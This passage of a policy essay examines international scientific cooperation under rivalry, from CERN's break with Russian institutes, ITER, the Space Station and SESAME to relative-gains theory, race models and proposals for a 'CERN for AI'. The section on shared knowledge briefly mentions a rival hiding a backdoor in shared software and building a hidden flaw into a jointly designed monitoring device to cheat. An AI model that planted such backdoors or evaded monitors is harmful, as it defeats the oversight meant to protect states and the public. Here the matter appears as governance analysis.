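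The scientists also quarrelled over author lists. A paper from one of CERN's large detectors can have thousands of authors, each listed with an institute. After the invasion, some physicists refused to publish alongside institutes whose leaders had endorsed the war, while others refused to drop colleagues who had done the work. For about a year, the teams posted papers online without full author lists and held them back from journals. In spring 2023 they agreed to leave out the names of Russian institutes but keep the names of Russian authors, with a note that their institute had a cooperation agreement with CERN. This allowed the papers to appear in journals without requiring anyone to change their mind about the war.

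### Why CERN kept its agreement with Dubna

Dubna, the laboratory that the Soviet Union and its allies founded in 1956, is on Russian soil but is legally an international organisation, and the countries that do research there include North Korea. Its agreement with CERN ran until January 2025, according to CERN (2022). In March 2024 a proposal to let that agreement lapse too failed to win two-thirds of the votes in CERN's Council, according to T-invariant, an online magazine about Russian science. In June the Council decided to continue the agreement. CERN's spokesperson, Arnaud Marsollier, explained to Swissinfo that Dubna, like CERN, was a place where several countries did research together.

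Critics argue that this description is out of date. Russia now pays nearly 80% of Dubna's budget, a much larger share than the Soviet Union paid at first, and supplies 93% of the staff. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's detectors, told Physics Today that Dubna collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes under foreign sanctions for acquiring goods for the military. Vladimir Putin visited in June 2024 for a meeting on defence and security. ZN.UA's *False neutrality of Russian science* adds that the town has a design bureau and a factory that makes parts for military aircraft, although their proximity proves little about the institute's own work.

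The critics seem to be right about who controls Dubna, but its legal status still gave governments that wanted to keep a link with Russian science a respectable reason to do so. That link is limited to existing projects and to scientists already involved with CERN. T-invariant reported that Russian and Belarusian scientists were joining Dubna to get new CERN passes, so the exception also gave some people a way around the ban.

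Dubna has partners elsewhere. According to the institute's newsletter (JINR, 2026), in February 2026 it signed an agreement with KEK, Japan's accelerator laboratory, and for the first time kept two opposing beams circulating for a long period in its new collider.

Neither policy had changed by mid-2026. CERN's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), the record of the June meeting, lists no new decision on Russia or Dubna.

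### Did the break betray CERN's purpose?

Hannes Jung, a German particle physicist, helped found the Science4Peace Forum after the invasion to promote science as a force for peace. He and other critics see the break as a rejection of CERN's historic role in bringing scientists together across borders. Sasha Glazov, a physicist in Hamburg who comes from Dubna, was inspired as a student by a summer school that CERN and Dubna ran together. He worries that without such opportunities, young Russian physicists may turn to China or use their skills for military work.

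History supports the critics. CERN still cites its work with Soviet scientists throughout the Cold War as evidence of its openness. Its physicists kept working at Serpukhov after Soviet tanks entered Prague in 1968, and they continued to work with Soviet scientists after the invasion of Afghanistan.

Supporters of the break reply that Russian institutes had taken sides. Several publicly endorsed the invasion, and the Council condemned their statements in March 2022. Hryn'ova saw the issue as whether to work with institutes that "support the war and work on military and dual-use projects". Gerson Sher, a retired American official who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successor states, also backs a boycott of Dubna if its scientists discuss helping the war effort. He says that this, unlike the Cold War, is "a hot war", but he expects relations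 to resume when the fighting ends.

Czechoslovakia had no formal tie to CERN in 1968, whereas Ukraine in 2022 was an associate member with scientists on many of the experiments. CERN also had more to lose from cutting ties with Moscow in 1968, because its physicists wanted to use the accelerator at Serpukhov. By 2022 Russia had no machine that CERN needed. CERN's tolerance during the Cold War may therefore have come from self-interest as well as principle.

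The charge of betrayal is fair in one respect, since CERN never cut off a country's institutes in this way during the Cold War. It is less fair if it implies that CERN was once apolitical, because its founders set rules that let them keep the Soviet bloc out. Nobody has shown that cutting off the institutes affected the war or drove physicists into weapons work.

### Why Russia stayed in ITER and on the Space Station

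Russia kept its place in ITER, the joint fusion reactor being built in southern France. Seven members signed the ITER agreement in 2006: Russia, the European Union, the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea. Members may leave, but the agreement has no procedure for expelling one.

The members also contribute to ITER mostly by supplying finished parts. Russia's share is about 9%, and it includes one of the six ring-shaped magnets that help hold the hot gas in place. A shipyard in St Petersburg built the magnet, which is about nine metres across. It left Russia by sea in November 2022 and reached the site early the next year, while European governments were cutting most other technical ties with Russia. Ordering a replacement would have taken the other members years.

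The International Space Station is an even clearer case of dependence. Fifteen countries, including the United States and Russia, signed the current agreement on it in 1998. The American side supplies most of the electricity, and Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps the station from losing altitude, so neither side could simply detach its part and keep flying it.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the International Space Station. At the time, only Russian spacecraft could carry crews there. In 2022 Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency, hinted that without Russia the station might come down on Europe or the United States. That July his successor, Yury Borisov, announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024. That month the two agencies also agreed to carry each other's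 crew members, and in 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028.

Russia was legally free to leave the station, since any partner can withdraw with a year's notice. It probably stayed because it had nowhere else to send its cosmonauts, as its planned replacement had not been built. The United States has been reducing its dependence on Russia. It has tested using American cargo ships to raise the station's orbit, and NASA has hired SpaceX to build the craft that will eventually bring the station down.

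Dependence on Russia did not stop the European Space Agency from suspending a joint Mars mission in March 2022. The agency had planned to send a rover that September using a Russian rocket and landing platform, and the rover is now due to launch in 2028. The agency kept working with Russia on the Space Station. Suspending the Mars mission cost money and delayed the rover by six years, but ending the station partnership would have endangered a crew in orbit and a facility that had taken decades to build.

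### The Wolf Amendment and China's own station

China was never a partner in the International Space Station, and since 2011 an American law has made even modest cooperation difficult. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia who was worried about espionage and human rights, inserted a clause into a spending bill that barred NASA from using its money for bilateral projects with the Chinese government or Chinese companies. Congress has renewed the clause ever since. Later versions allow exceptions if NASA consults the FBI, certifies that no sensitive technology will leak and notifies Congress beforehand. The clause does not cover projects involving several countries.

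Cautious officials have sometimes applied the ban more broadly than its text requires. In 2013 NASA staff turned away Chinese astronomers from a conference on distant planets at a NASA centre in California. Several American scientists announced a boycott, Wolf himself said that the law did not apply to such meetings, and NASA reversed the decision.

China launched the first part of its own permanent space station in 2021 and completed the basic structure the following year. The Chinese government had approved a programme leading to a station in 1992, nineteen years before the Wolf Amendment, so it would probably have built one anyway, although critics of the amendment sometimes present the station as its result. It is also hard to show that the amendment slowed China down. The United States clearly gave up a regular working relationship with the only other country that runs a space station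 of its own. Some contact continues, and in 2025 China agreed to lend samples from the Moon to researchers in several countries, including some at two American universities.

### SESAME: Iran and Israel in one laboratory

SESAME is a synchrotron, a ring in which fast electrons give off intense X-rays that scientists use to examine anything from battery materials to ancient manuscripts. It opened in 2017 at Allan, north-west of Amman. Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. In *From dreams to beams*, the Israeli physicist Eliezer Rabinovici (2023) recalls that the founders copied SESAME's statutes largely from CERN's.

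Some of the members do not recognise one another, so the founders had each government send its membership papers to UNESCO rather than to the other governments. They chose Jordan as the host because it had diplomatic relations with everyone involved. These arrangements allowed the governments to join, but did not ensure that members could travel or pay. Egypt once failed to issue visas to a group of Iranian scientists for a users' meeting, according to Physics Today's *Progress and problems with Middle East light source* (2007).

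In January 2010 a bomb in Tehran killed Masoud Alimohammadi, an Iranian physicist who took part in the SESAME synchrotron project. That November assassins killed a second member of the Iranian delegation, Majid Shahriari. Iran blamed Israel, which did not admit responsibility. The other participants held a minute's silence for Alimohammadi. Brumfiel's *Synchrotron project weathers Middle-East storm* describes how the project continued through the killings and the Egyptian revolution.

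Iran stayed in the project, and in March 2012 it, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each promised an extra $5 million towards building the machine. The other three paid. Iran said that it recognised its promise but that sanctions prevented payment, and it still had not paid when Lausi, Gillies and Heuer (2025) described the laboratory in *SESAME*. Even so, its promise helped to persuade the European Union to contribute.

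By 2025 SESAME had received 1,038 proposals for experiments from 45 countries, and its users had published 133 papers. This is a good record for a laboratory whose budget in 2022 was about $5.3 million. But Pakistan had indicated that it was inclined to leave. SESAME also aims to bring the region's people together in peace, and Lausi and colleagues, two of whom work for SESAME, admit that this goal "remains elusive".

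The German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, visited SESAME on 18 February 2026, according to Petra's *German President Visits SESAME, Reviews Scientific Cooperation* (2026). Germany had recently announced that it intended to become an associate member. Ten days after the visit, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. By May, air strikes had hit more than 30 Iranian universities, according to Iranian officials quoted in SciDev.Net's *Iran war hits ‘centres of hope’, halts science research* (2026), and sanctions made damaged equipment expensive or impossible to replace. *Researchers express ‘grave concern’ over attacks on Iranian institutions and science* (Banks, 2026) reports that almost 1,400 people, including two Nobel laureates, signed a letter of protest. On 17 July Jordan, which hosts SESAME, shot down three Iranian missiles in its airspace, according to *Jordan says it intercepted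 Iranian missiles, urges U.S.-Iran ceasefire and diplomacy* (Alsaidi, 2026).

SESAME kept going. Its Council met on 19 and 20 May at the European synchrotron in Grenoble. The hosts, ESRF (2026), still listed both Iran and Israel as members but did not report which delegations came. SESAME then invited proposals, due in September, for experiments between January and June 2027. Before the war, SESAME (2025) had expected that round to begin in October 2026. The war is an obvious possible cause of the three-month delay, but SESAME has not given a reason. Iran and Israel remain members on paper, but it is much more doubtful whether Iranian scientists can get to Jordan or have working laboratories to return to.

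Iran has treated nuclear inspectors very differently from SESAME. Arab News' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran refused to let the IAEA inspect those sites until the war ended and the United States had met Iran's terms. Belonging to SESAME is a small burden for Iran and reveals nothing about its weapons potential, while an inspection could reveal to its enemies what their bombs had missed.

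### Membership or dependence?

The cases differ in several ways at once.

| Project | Partner's legal status | Dependence on the partner | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN and Russia | Observer with a five-year agreement | Moderate; CERN could replace most of what it lost | Two-thirds of CERN's members | Ended in November 2024 |
| CERN and Dubna | International organisation with its own agreement | Low | CERN's members, who lacked two-thirds for a break | Existing work continues |
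| ITER and Russia | Full member | High; Russia makes essential parts | Member governments | Russia stayed |
| Space Station and Russia | Full partner, free to leave | Very high on both sides | Partner governments | Russia committed until 2028 |
| European Mars rover and Russia | Partner under an agreement between agencies | High; Russian rocket and lander | European Space Agency | Ended in 2022 |
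| NASA and China | No standing partnership | Very low | US Congress | Bilateral work mostly barred |
| SESAME, Iran and Israel | Both full members | Low | Each member government | Both still members in May 2026 |

Dependence explains the Space Station well and ITER fairly well, but it does not explain the Mars rover or SESAME, which could easily manage without Iran's money. Full membership fits more cases. None of the full members in the table lost its place, whereas Russia's cooperation with CERN and its part in the Mars mission rested on agreements that the other side could end. Dubna is a partial exception, because it had only an agreement with CERN but kept it.

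Membership probably matters because it changes what the other governments have to do. CERN's members could let an agreement with a non-member run out after giving notice, but they could have expelled a full member only for failing to meet its obligations to CERN. Invading a neighbour is not obviously such a failure. In January 2023 Rabinovici, then president of CERN's Council, praised SESAME's members for keeping "bridges for understanding" through decades of conflict. Eleven months later the Council voted to end cooperation with Russia. But SESAME's members included enemies from both sides of a conflict, whereas only one side of the war in Ukraine had a seat at CERN.

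Seven cases cannot prove this, especially since five involve Russia and the same war. Governments also tend to offer full membership to partners whose money or equipment they need, so the effects of membership and dependence are hard to separate. SESAME may have survived mainly because it is cheap and has little military value, in which case its statutes mattered less. There are also counterexamples outside the table. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a treaty organisation that advises governments on fish stocks, suspended Russian delegates and experts in March 2022, although Russia was a full member.

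## Why do rival states limit what they share?

When the United States refused to release a laser for the experiments at Serpukhov, it made work harder for its own allies to keep a useful device from the Soviet Union. That choice makes sense for a government that cares about relative gains, meaning how much it gains from cooperation compared with its rival.

### Grieco's formula

Grieco (1988) gave the best-known statement of this concern in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. No authority stands above states to protect them, and a partner may later become an enemy, so each state tries above all to stop others from getting ahead of it. It may turn down a project that would benefit it because its partner would benefit more.

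Grieco expressed this as U = V - k(W - V). V is what a state gains from a project, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds the gap between them. U is what the project is worth to the state after accounting for that gap, and the state takes part if U is above zero. Grieco held that k is always positive, even between allies, though it is presumably much larger between enemies. A few examples in arbitrary units show how the formula works for a state A and its rival B.

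| A's gain | B's gain | Worth to A | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Accepts at any k |
| 4 | 6 | 4 - 2k | Accepts if k is below 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 - 4k | Refuses once k passes 0.5 |

The even split resembles the pooling of observations, as in the International Geophysical Year, when each side received readings it could not take itself. A gain of 4 against 6 is closer to a joint experiment in which both sides get results but one also learns a good deal of engineering. The lopsided case, 2 against 6, arises when a leader works with a laggard on a contested technology such as advanced chips. The leader already knows most of what the project will teach, so it is mainly training its competitor. Tucker (1991), in *Partners and rivals*, modelled this problem for joint work on advanced technology, with the stronger partner weighing its benefit from the project against the loss of its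 lead.

In the second example, B gains more, so the project is worth 6 + 2k to it, and the more B cares about the gap, the keener it is. B could win A over by paying a larger share of the costs. If B handed over 1 unit, each side would gain 5 and, with no gap, k would no longer matter. This works well when the gains are money, but it is harder to compensate a government for knowledge that its rival could use in a war.

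In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) found two problems with the formula. The formula is more lenient than Grieco's own account, in which a state refuses if its partner gains more. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the project is still worth 25 - 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, so by the formula it should accept. The formula also leaves out what happens if the state refuses. A country facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it.

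Lieshout's second objection matters greatly for research on shared dangers. Suppose A and B would each lose 5 in an accident without the 2-and-6 project. A should then compare 2 - 4k with -5, and it will accept the project until k passes 1.75, instead of 0.5. Safety research should therefore be easier to share than research that only makes a technology more powerful, provided both governments believe the accident could happen.

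Another difficulty is that nobody can observe k. Inferring a high k from a government's refusal does not explain the refusal. The formula is more useful for comparing projects between the same two states than for predicting whether they will cooperate at all.

### Does it help to have more members?

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains get in the way of cooperation between two states, but argued that they matter much less when there are more competitors. Suppose ten states join a project in which B gains 6 and the others, including A, gain 4 each. If B were A's only partner, A would refuse to join once k, the weight it gives to the gap in gains, passed 2. If A compares itself with the average of the other nine, which is about 4.2, the gap nearly disappears, and A takes part until k passes 18. Staying out would also leave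 A behind all nine others.

This example's weak point is its use of an average. If A fears only B, the other eight members make no difference and the limit is still 2. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal replied with another proof, without those assumptions, that the effect shrinks as the number of states grows.

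Snidal also accepted that relative gains may still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. This exception applies to AI, where the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else. CERN had twelve founding members, several of them similarly powerful, and no two were competing for supremacy in physics. Adding more countries to an AI laboratory would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other.

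### When shared knowledge leaks

Rivals seldom know in advance how much each will gain, because knowledge spreads beyond the purpose for which they shared it. This is a particular problem with dual use, where the same knowledge serves civilian and military purposes. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish four risks of doing AI safety research with a rival:

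- The work may make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It may help the rival more than it helps the state that shares.
- It may expose secrets about something other than AI.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Safety research carries the first risk because methods that make a system safer often make it more useful too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This can discourage harmful answers, but it also makes the model better at doing what its users want. The third risk arises when researchers need to know what they are protecting. To estimate how badly an AI system could damage a country's power grid or networks, they may need a detailed account of the weaknesses in that infrastructure, which no government wants to give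 a rival.

Leaks can also benefit both sides. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Bucknall and colleagues consider such ventures a significant boost to China's technology industry. But in 2015 a team at the same laboratory introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks and were adopted by developers worldwide. A government that had blocked the laboratory in 1998 to protect its lead would also have lost that advance, which it could not have foreseen.

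States can sometimes share a safety device without revealing how the weapon itself works. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both governments wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the warheads worked. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the systems they protect, because developers build many of them into a model during training.

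### The price of checking

A government might accept the risk of leaks if it could check what its rival did with the knowledge, but inspections can also reveal what the rival wants to keep secret. Zaidi and Dafoe found this problem in the Baruch Plan, where enough inspection to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets. Similarly, an inspector counting the chips in a data centre may also learn what kind they are, where they are vulnerable and how the owner guards the building.

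One remedy is to limit what the inspector can see. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could examine the aircraft beforehand or insist on supplying its own. The experts in Geneva had proposed something similar in 1958 for collecting air samples.

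Another approach is to have inspectors confirm a specific claim without searching for new information. In an example from Bucknall and colleagues, inspectors would confirm that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset that both sides already know about, which would reveal much less than finding out what data the developer used. Some proposed devices for monitoring computing power would also work without detailed knowledge of the chips they monitor.

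These methods require rivals to trust the equipment rather than each other. If two rivals design a monitoring device together, one may build in a hidden flaw that lets it cheat while appearing to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. That would probably catch many of them, but it would also show how the device works to anyone looking for a way round it.

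Inspectors who are only allowed to count chips at declared sites can't detect chips at undeclared ones, and the more a government worries about undeclared sites, the more access it will demand. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat it as an open question whether states would ever accept the monitoring needed for an agreement to restrict superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

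### Will the partner stay?

Even if inspection works today, a partner may change its mind later. Oye (1985) explains in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises, because no higher authority can enforce them. The United States, for example, left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed a year later. This is a particular worry for a state that shares knowledge because, although it can stop paying a subscription, it cannot take back what its partner has learned.

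Precautions against a partner whose intentions are uncertain can increase mistrust. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models states that are unsure whether others want their territory. Each state arms to deter an attack, but the expense makes peace less attractive to it. The others then have more reason to fear it and to arm in turn.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows why the leader in a race often cannot pay its rival to stay out. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once it is so far ahead that the rival can no longer catch up. The rival can foresee this, so it will not agree. If the leader pays everything at the start, the rival can take the money and keep racing.

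Stafford and Trager propose instead that the leader share some of its technology while the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind. Each transfer of knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal. This makes sharing risky for the leader, but it also makes the leader's promise believable, because the leader has a continuing reason to keep it. In their model, such a bargain can hold even when the two sides cannot monitor each other perfectly.

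But when being first brings large rewards, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has no need to offer anything, and a laggard that is nearly level may prefer to keep racing. The model also treats knowledge as something that can be counted in units, which is a problem in practice. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular discoveries on a schedule.

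Their historical parallel is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About forty countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Alliances explain part of that restraint, and critics argue that civilian help has sometimes spread weapons technology. The parallel is also weaker for a contest between two great powers, because most of the countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons were not about to overtake the United States or the Soviet Union.

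### How safer technology can make a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that sharing safety knowledge can backfire, even though it has so far looked like the easiest case for cooperation because both sides lose from an accident.

In the model, two states race to deploy a powerful technology. Each is at one of three levels of knowledge and has some chance of moving up each round. A state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. From the second level on, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Choosing the more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster. At the third level, the technology is completely safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by an amount between 0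 and 1, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. Even bitter enemies would therefore rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Suppose scientists find a way to make the most powerful version safer and share it with both sides. If the two states behave as before, a disaster becomes less likely. But a state that was waiting because of the danger may now deploy, which puts pressure on its rival to do the same. This is called risk compensation, and it can outweigh the benefit of the safer design.

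Stafford and colleagues give an example in which enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states can hold off, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both would use the most powerful version if the laggard caught up. Below about 17%, each state immediately uses the most powerful version it has.

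If the other values in that example stay the same, cutting the danger of a single deployment from 25% to 15% raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 16%. A further cut to 6% lowers that chance to about 6%. The modest safety improvement gives the worst result in this example because it leads both states to deploy while deployment is still dangerous.

This happens only if the states were holding back to begin with. If they are already using their most powerful versions, any improvement in safety reduces the total risk. High enmity makes this more likely. Oddly, this means that sharing a small safety advance is more clearly helpful between bitter enemies than between moderate rivals. Even so, greater enmity never lowers the total risk in the model and often raises it.

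Sharing can also change the gap between the two states, and the effect depends on the state that is behind. If that state is hostile and its less advanced technology still has a fair chance of winning, it will cut corners while behind, so helping it catch up can make the race safer. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, it will wait, and helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous. These results also hold with three states.

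Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what happens when states learn how capable their rivals are. States that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut safety drastically to win. A laboratory or panel that revealed each country's progress could therefore ease competition or intensify it. Their result for close races differs from the finding that a close race between bitter enemies can be safer, so the answer depends on how one models the race.

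None of this is evidence about how real governments behave. The model by Stafford and colleagues assumes that each state knows exactly how advanced the other is, and it considers only the least dangerous outcome when several are possible. It shows that sharing safety research can do harm, but not how often it does. The practical advice is fairly modest. Researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it is good enough to reduce the danger substantially, or work first on making a less powerful version of the technology safe, so that states have a reason to choose it.

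Rendall and colleagues argue that every state has a reason to share a reliable method of controlling superintelligent systems, because no state wants its rival to lose control of one. They think the other states would probably adopt the method. They also expect racing to promote secrecy and make joint safety research much harder, which is a reason to start early. Their argument is compatible with the race model, because it concerns a solution to the control problem, while the model's warning applies mainly to partial improvements. However, it may be hard to tell whether a given method is a solution or only a partial improvement.

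### Can rivalry create new organisations?

Two policy researchers, Leonard Lynn and Hal Salzman, are more hopeful. They argued in CERN Courier in January 2024 that growing tension and techno-nationalism (treating technology as a national asset to be guarded) create an opening for new organisations modelled on CERN. They compare the present with Europe after the Second World War, when physicists from recently hostile countries had to work together or leave the field to the United States and the Soviet Union. They think AI, disease and climate change create a similar need today, and that more countries now have the scientists to meet it.

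Lynn and Salzman admit that a new organisation would be harder to create than CERN was. CERN's founders were mostly Western Europeans who shared a discipline, and they included Nobel laureates who could enlist diplomats. A new organisation would have to bring together many more countries and cultures. It would also have to avoid capture by multinational companies, which they believe happened in the COVID response.

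Their history fits the theory of relative gains quite well. When France and West Germany were both far behind the United States in physics, each had less reason to mind if the other gained a little more from a joint laboratory. Countries that are behind in AI likewise have good reason to pool their money and scientists. But CERN's members were trying to catch up, and they did not include the two leaders in the field. Lynn and Salzman therefore make a plausible case for a laboratory shared by middle-ranking powers, but a much weaker case for a laboratory shared by the United States and China.

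A successful joint AI laboratory would also add a competitor. Stafford and colleagues suspect that two evenly matched powers find it harder to hold back when others join the race, because each then has less chance of being the first to develop technology that is both powerful and safe. A joint laboratory's effect on the race would depend largely on whether its members used it to build the most powerful systems or to study how to make them safe.

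## What would a CERN for AI do, and who would belong to it?

A "CERN for AI" could mean a laboratory that builds powerful AI, one that studies how to make AI safe, or a very large shared computer for universities. Its members might be every country, a group of American allies, or European states with a few close partners. Its purpose affects its membership, because the more powerful the technology it develops, the more carefully its members will want to choose who else gets it.

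The simplest version of a CERN for AI is a shared computer. Some academics have suggested that small groups of elite universities share computing centres costing at most $100 million. The computer scientist Pierre Baldi thinks at least a hundred times as much is needed, and points to CERN's Large Hadron Collider and NASA's James Webb Space Telescope as projects of the right size. A shared computer is also the version most like CERN, which provides machines for physicists who mostly have jobs elsewhere. Any group of rich countries could pay for it without the United States or China, but it would govern little beyond the use of its own machines.

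### From Gary Marcus to Demis Hassabis

In July 2017, Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had recently sold an AI company to Uber, made an early case in the New York Times for an AI effort like CERN. His essay, reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat and discussed on the blog New Savanna (2017), does not use the phrase "CERN for AI". Marcus envied particle physicists, who had thousands of colleagues, billions of dollars and a few well-defined goals. He argued that a machine that could really read would have to parse sentences, connect them to other knowledge and infer what the writer had left out, and that each task could occupy a university laboratory for a lifetime. He added that companies had more money but spent it on narrow problems such as placing advertisements, and that even OpenAI had only about 50 staff. Marcus therefore proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, with the results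 as a public good. He did not mention dangerous AI or rivalry between states.

Marcus was wrong about the companies, which within a few years had built systems that read well, largely by scaling up the deep learning he thought insufficient. He still found CERN a useful example, and discussed it with the host Anja Kaspersen in Carnegie Council's podcast *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021). Others became interested in the comparison because they were concerned about safety. According to Chatham House, Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, argued that an international laboratory could do AI research in a controlled setting without pressure to make a profit.

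Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described a much more ambitious version in a Bloomberg interview in Davos on 20 January 2026, which Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* quotes. Emily Chang asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models, if every other company agreed, so that regulators and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied. He said he had long dreamed of an "international CERN equivalent for AI", where the world's best minds would work together on the final steps to artificial general intelligence (AI with all the cognitive abilities of a person). Philosophers, social scientists and economists would help decide what people wanted from it.

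Hassabis added that a pause would be useless unless the whole world agreed on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". In the meantime he was counting on the heads of the leading laboratories to cooperate, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of the interview. Nonzero points out that a promise to stop if everyone else does is easy to make when nobody expects the others to stop.

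Marcus had wanted something like CERN because he thought companies could not make the breakthrough alone, whereas Hassabis wanted it because he thought they were getting close to it. Hassabis's version depends heavily on both the United States and China, and he says a pause without them would achieve nothing.

### A laboratory that only studies safety

Elliot Jones, in the Chatham House essay on "depoliticized cooperation", considers a laboratory that would study AI safety and leave others to build the most capable systems. It would have its own data centres. Companies would let its researchers test models under agreed conditions, known as structured access, and see the training data. The researchers could then compare models from competing companies, which no single company can do. They would also produce resources that companies have little reason to fund because competitors could use them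 too, such as robustness tests, auditing tools and datasets for finding bias. Jones suggests that a representative sample of humanity could help decide what "safety" should cover.

Access to the models is probably the hardest of the many hurdles Jones lists. The laboratory would not control the most capable models, so it would depend on companies to explain them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have promised to open their models to selected researchers, but those promises are voluntary. Governments require aerospace companies to share safety information and could require the same of AI companies, although the American government is best placed to compel these three. Companies would also have legitimate concerns about leaks, since some tests may require a copy of the model.

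Staffing would be difficult too. Good researchers may prefer to work at the companies with the newest models, and if the laboratory did attract them, those companies would lose people who might have noticed a danger early. Jones also worries that large technology companies could capture the laboratory. He thinks a council like CERN's, with one vote for each state, would offer some protection. Such a council probably would limit the influence of lobbying, but it would not help much if a company threatened to withdraw its models.

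A CERN for AI might take less time to build than the Large Hadron Collider, which more than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to design and build over a decade. The owners of a data centre can start small and add chips later, provided they can get them. No laboratory could find every danger in advance, because some appear only when people put a system to a particular use, such as deciding who receives welfare payments. Jones therefore wants the laboratory to work alongside regulation.

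In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a similar laboratory, called the AI Safety Project. The group, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, offered practical answers to some of these difficulties. Safety researchers could hold posts at both a company and the Project, and companies could limit access to what each kind of research needs. Researchers who test for dangerous abilities can often query a model remotely, without having a copy. Those who study how a model works inside need its weights (the numbers it learns in training), but they may be able to use an older, less sensitive model. Older models are suitable only as long as new ones resemble them in the ways that matter for safety.

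Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments to lead the Project at first, together with leading companies and civil society groups. They wanted broad membership later, so that developers around the world would take notice of the Project's research. Neither their plan nor Jones's would need China at the start, but both would need American companies. Without those companies, researchers could still study models with published weights. Regulators could adopt the resulting tests, but the laboratory itself could not make any company take or pass them.

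In a table that matches international functions to goals, Ho and colleagues answer "maybe" to whether safety research would ensure that AI is safe, and "no" to whether it would manage geopolitical risks. They answer "yes" for geopolitical risks only for monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips.

### Access to AI in return for accepting rules

Ho and colleagues also describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop advanced AI and give many countries access to it. They compare it with Gavi, an alliance that negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines, and with the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel. One purpose would be to help people whom companies serve badly, for example because a model costs too much or does not work well in their language.

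The more speculative purpose is to offer countries access to the Collaborative's technology if they regulate AI more strictly or restrict their military use of it. This resembles the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it would give a scientific organisation some influence over how governments behave. Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral coalition with its own powerful AI might also make countries less afraid of falling behind in the race. Its experts could use that AI to repair weaknesses in power grids and other infrastructure, or to check that countries were following the rules.

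Any AI valuable enough to change a government's behaviour is probably also dangerous to spread. Ho and colleagues accept that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, but those may be the states whose behaviour most needs to change. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would do much for poor countries, which may lack the infrastructure and trained people to use the technology.

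The Collaborative would need at least one supplier of advanced AI, most obviously an American or Chinese company. If a company agreed but the American and Chinese governments stayed out, the Collaborative could still offer smaller countries a worthwhile deal and influence how they regulate AI. It would have little to offer the United States and China, which already have advanced AI.

### Brundage's single civilian project

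Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a “CERN for AI”*, proposes something far larger. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wants companies and countries to merge their most advanced AI work into one civilian project, which would in time overtake everyone else. It would have four overlapping steps:

1. Members design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
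2. They pool their safety research and agree on a plan for making AI more capable while keeping it aligned with human values.
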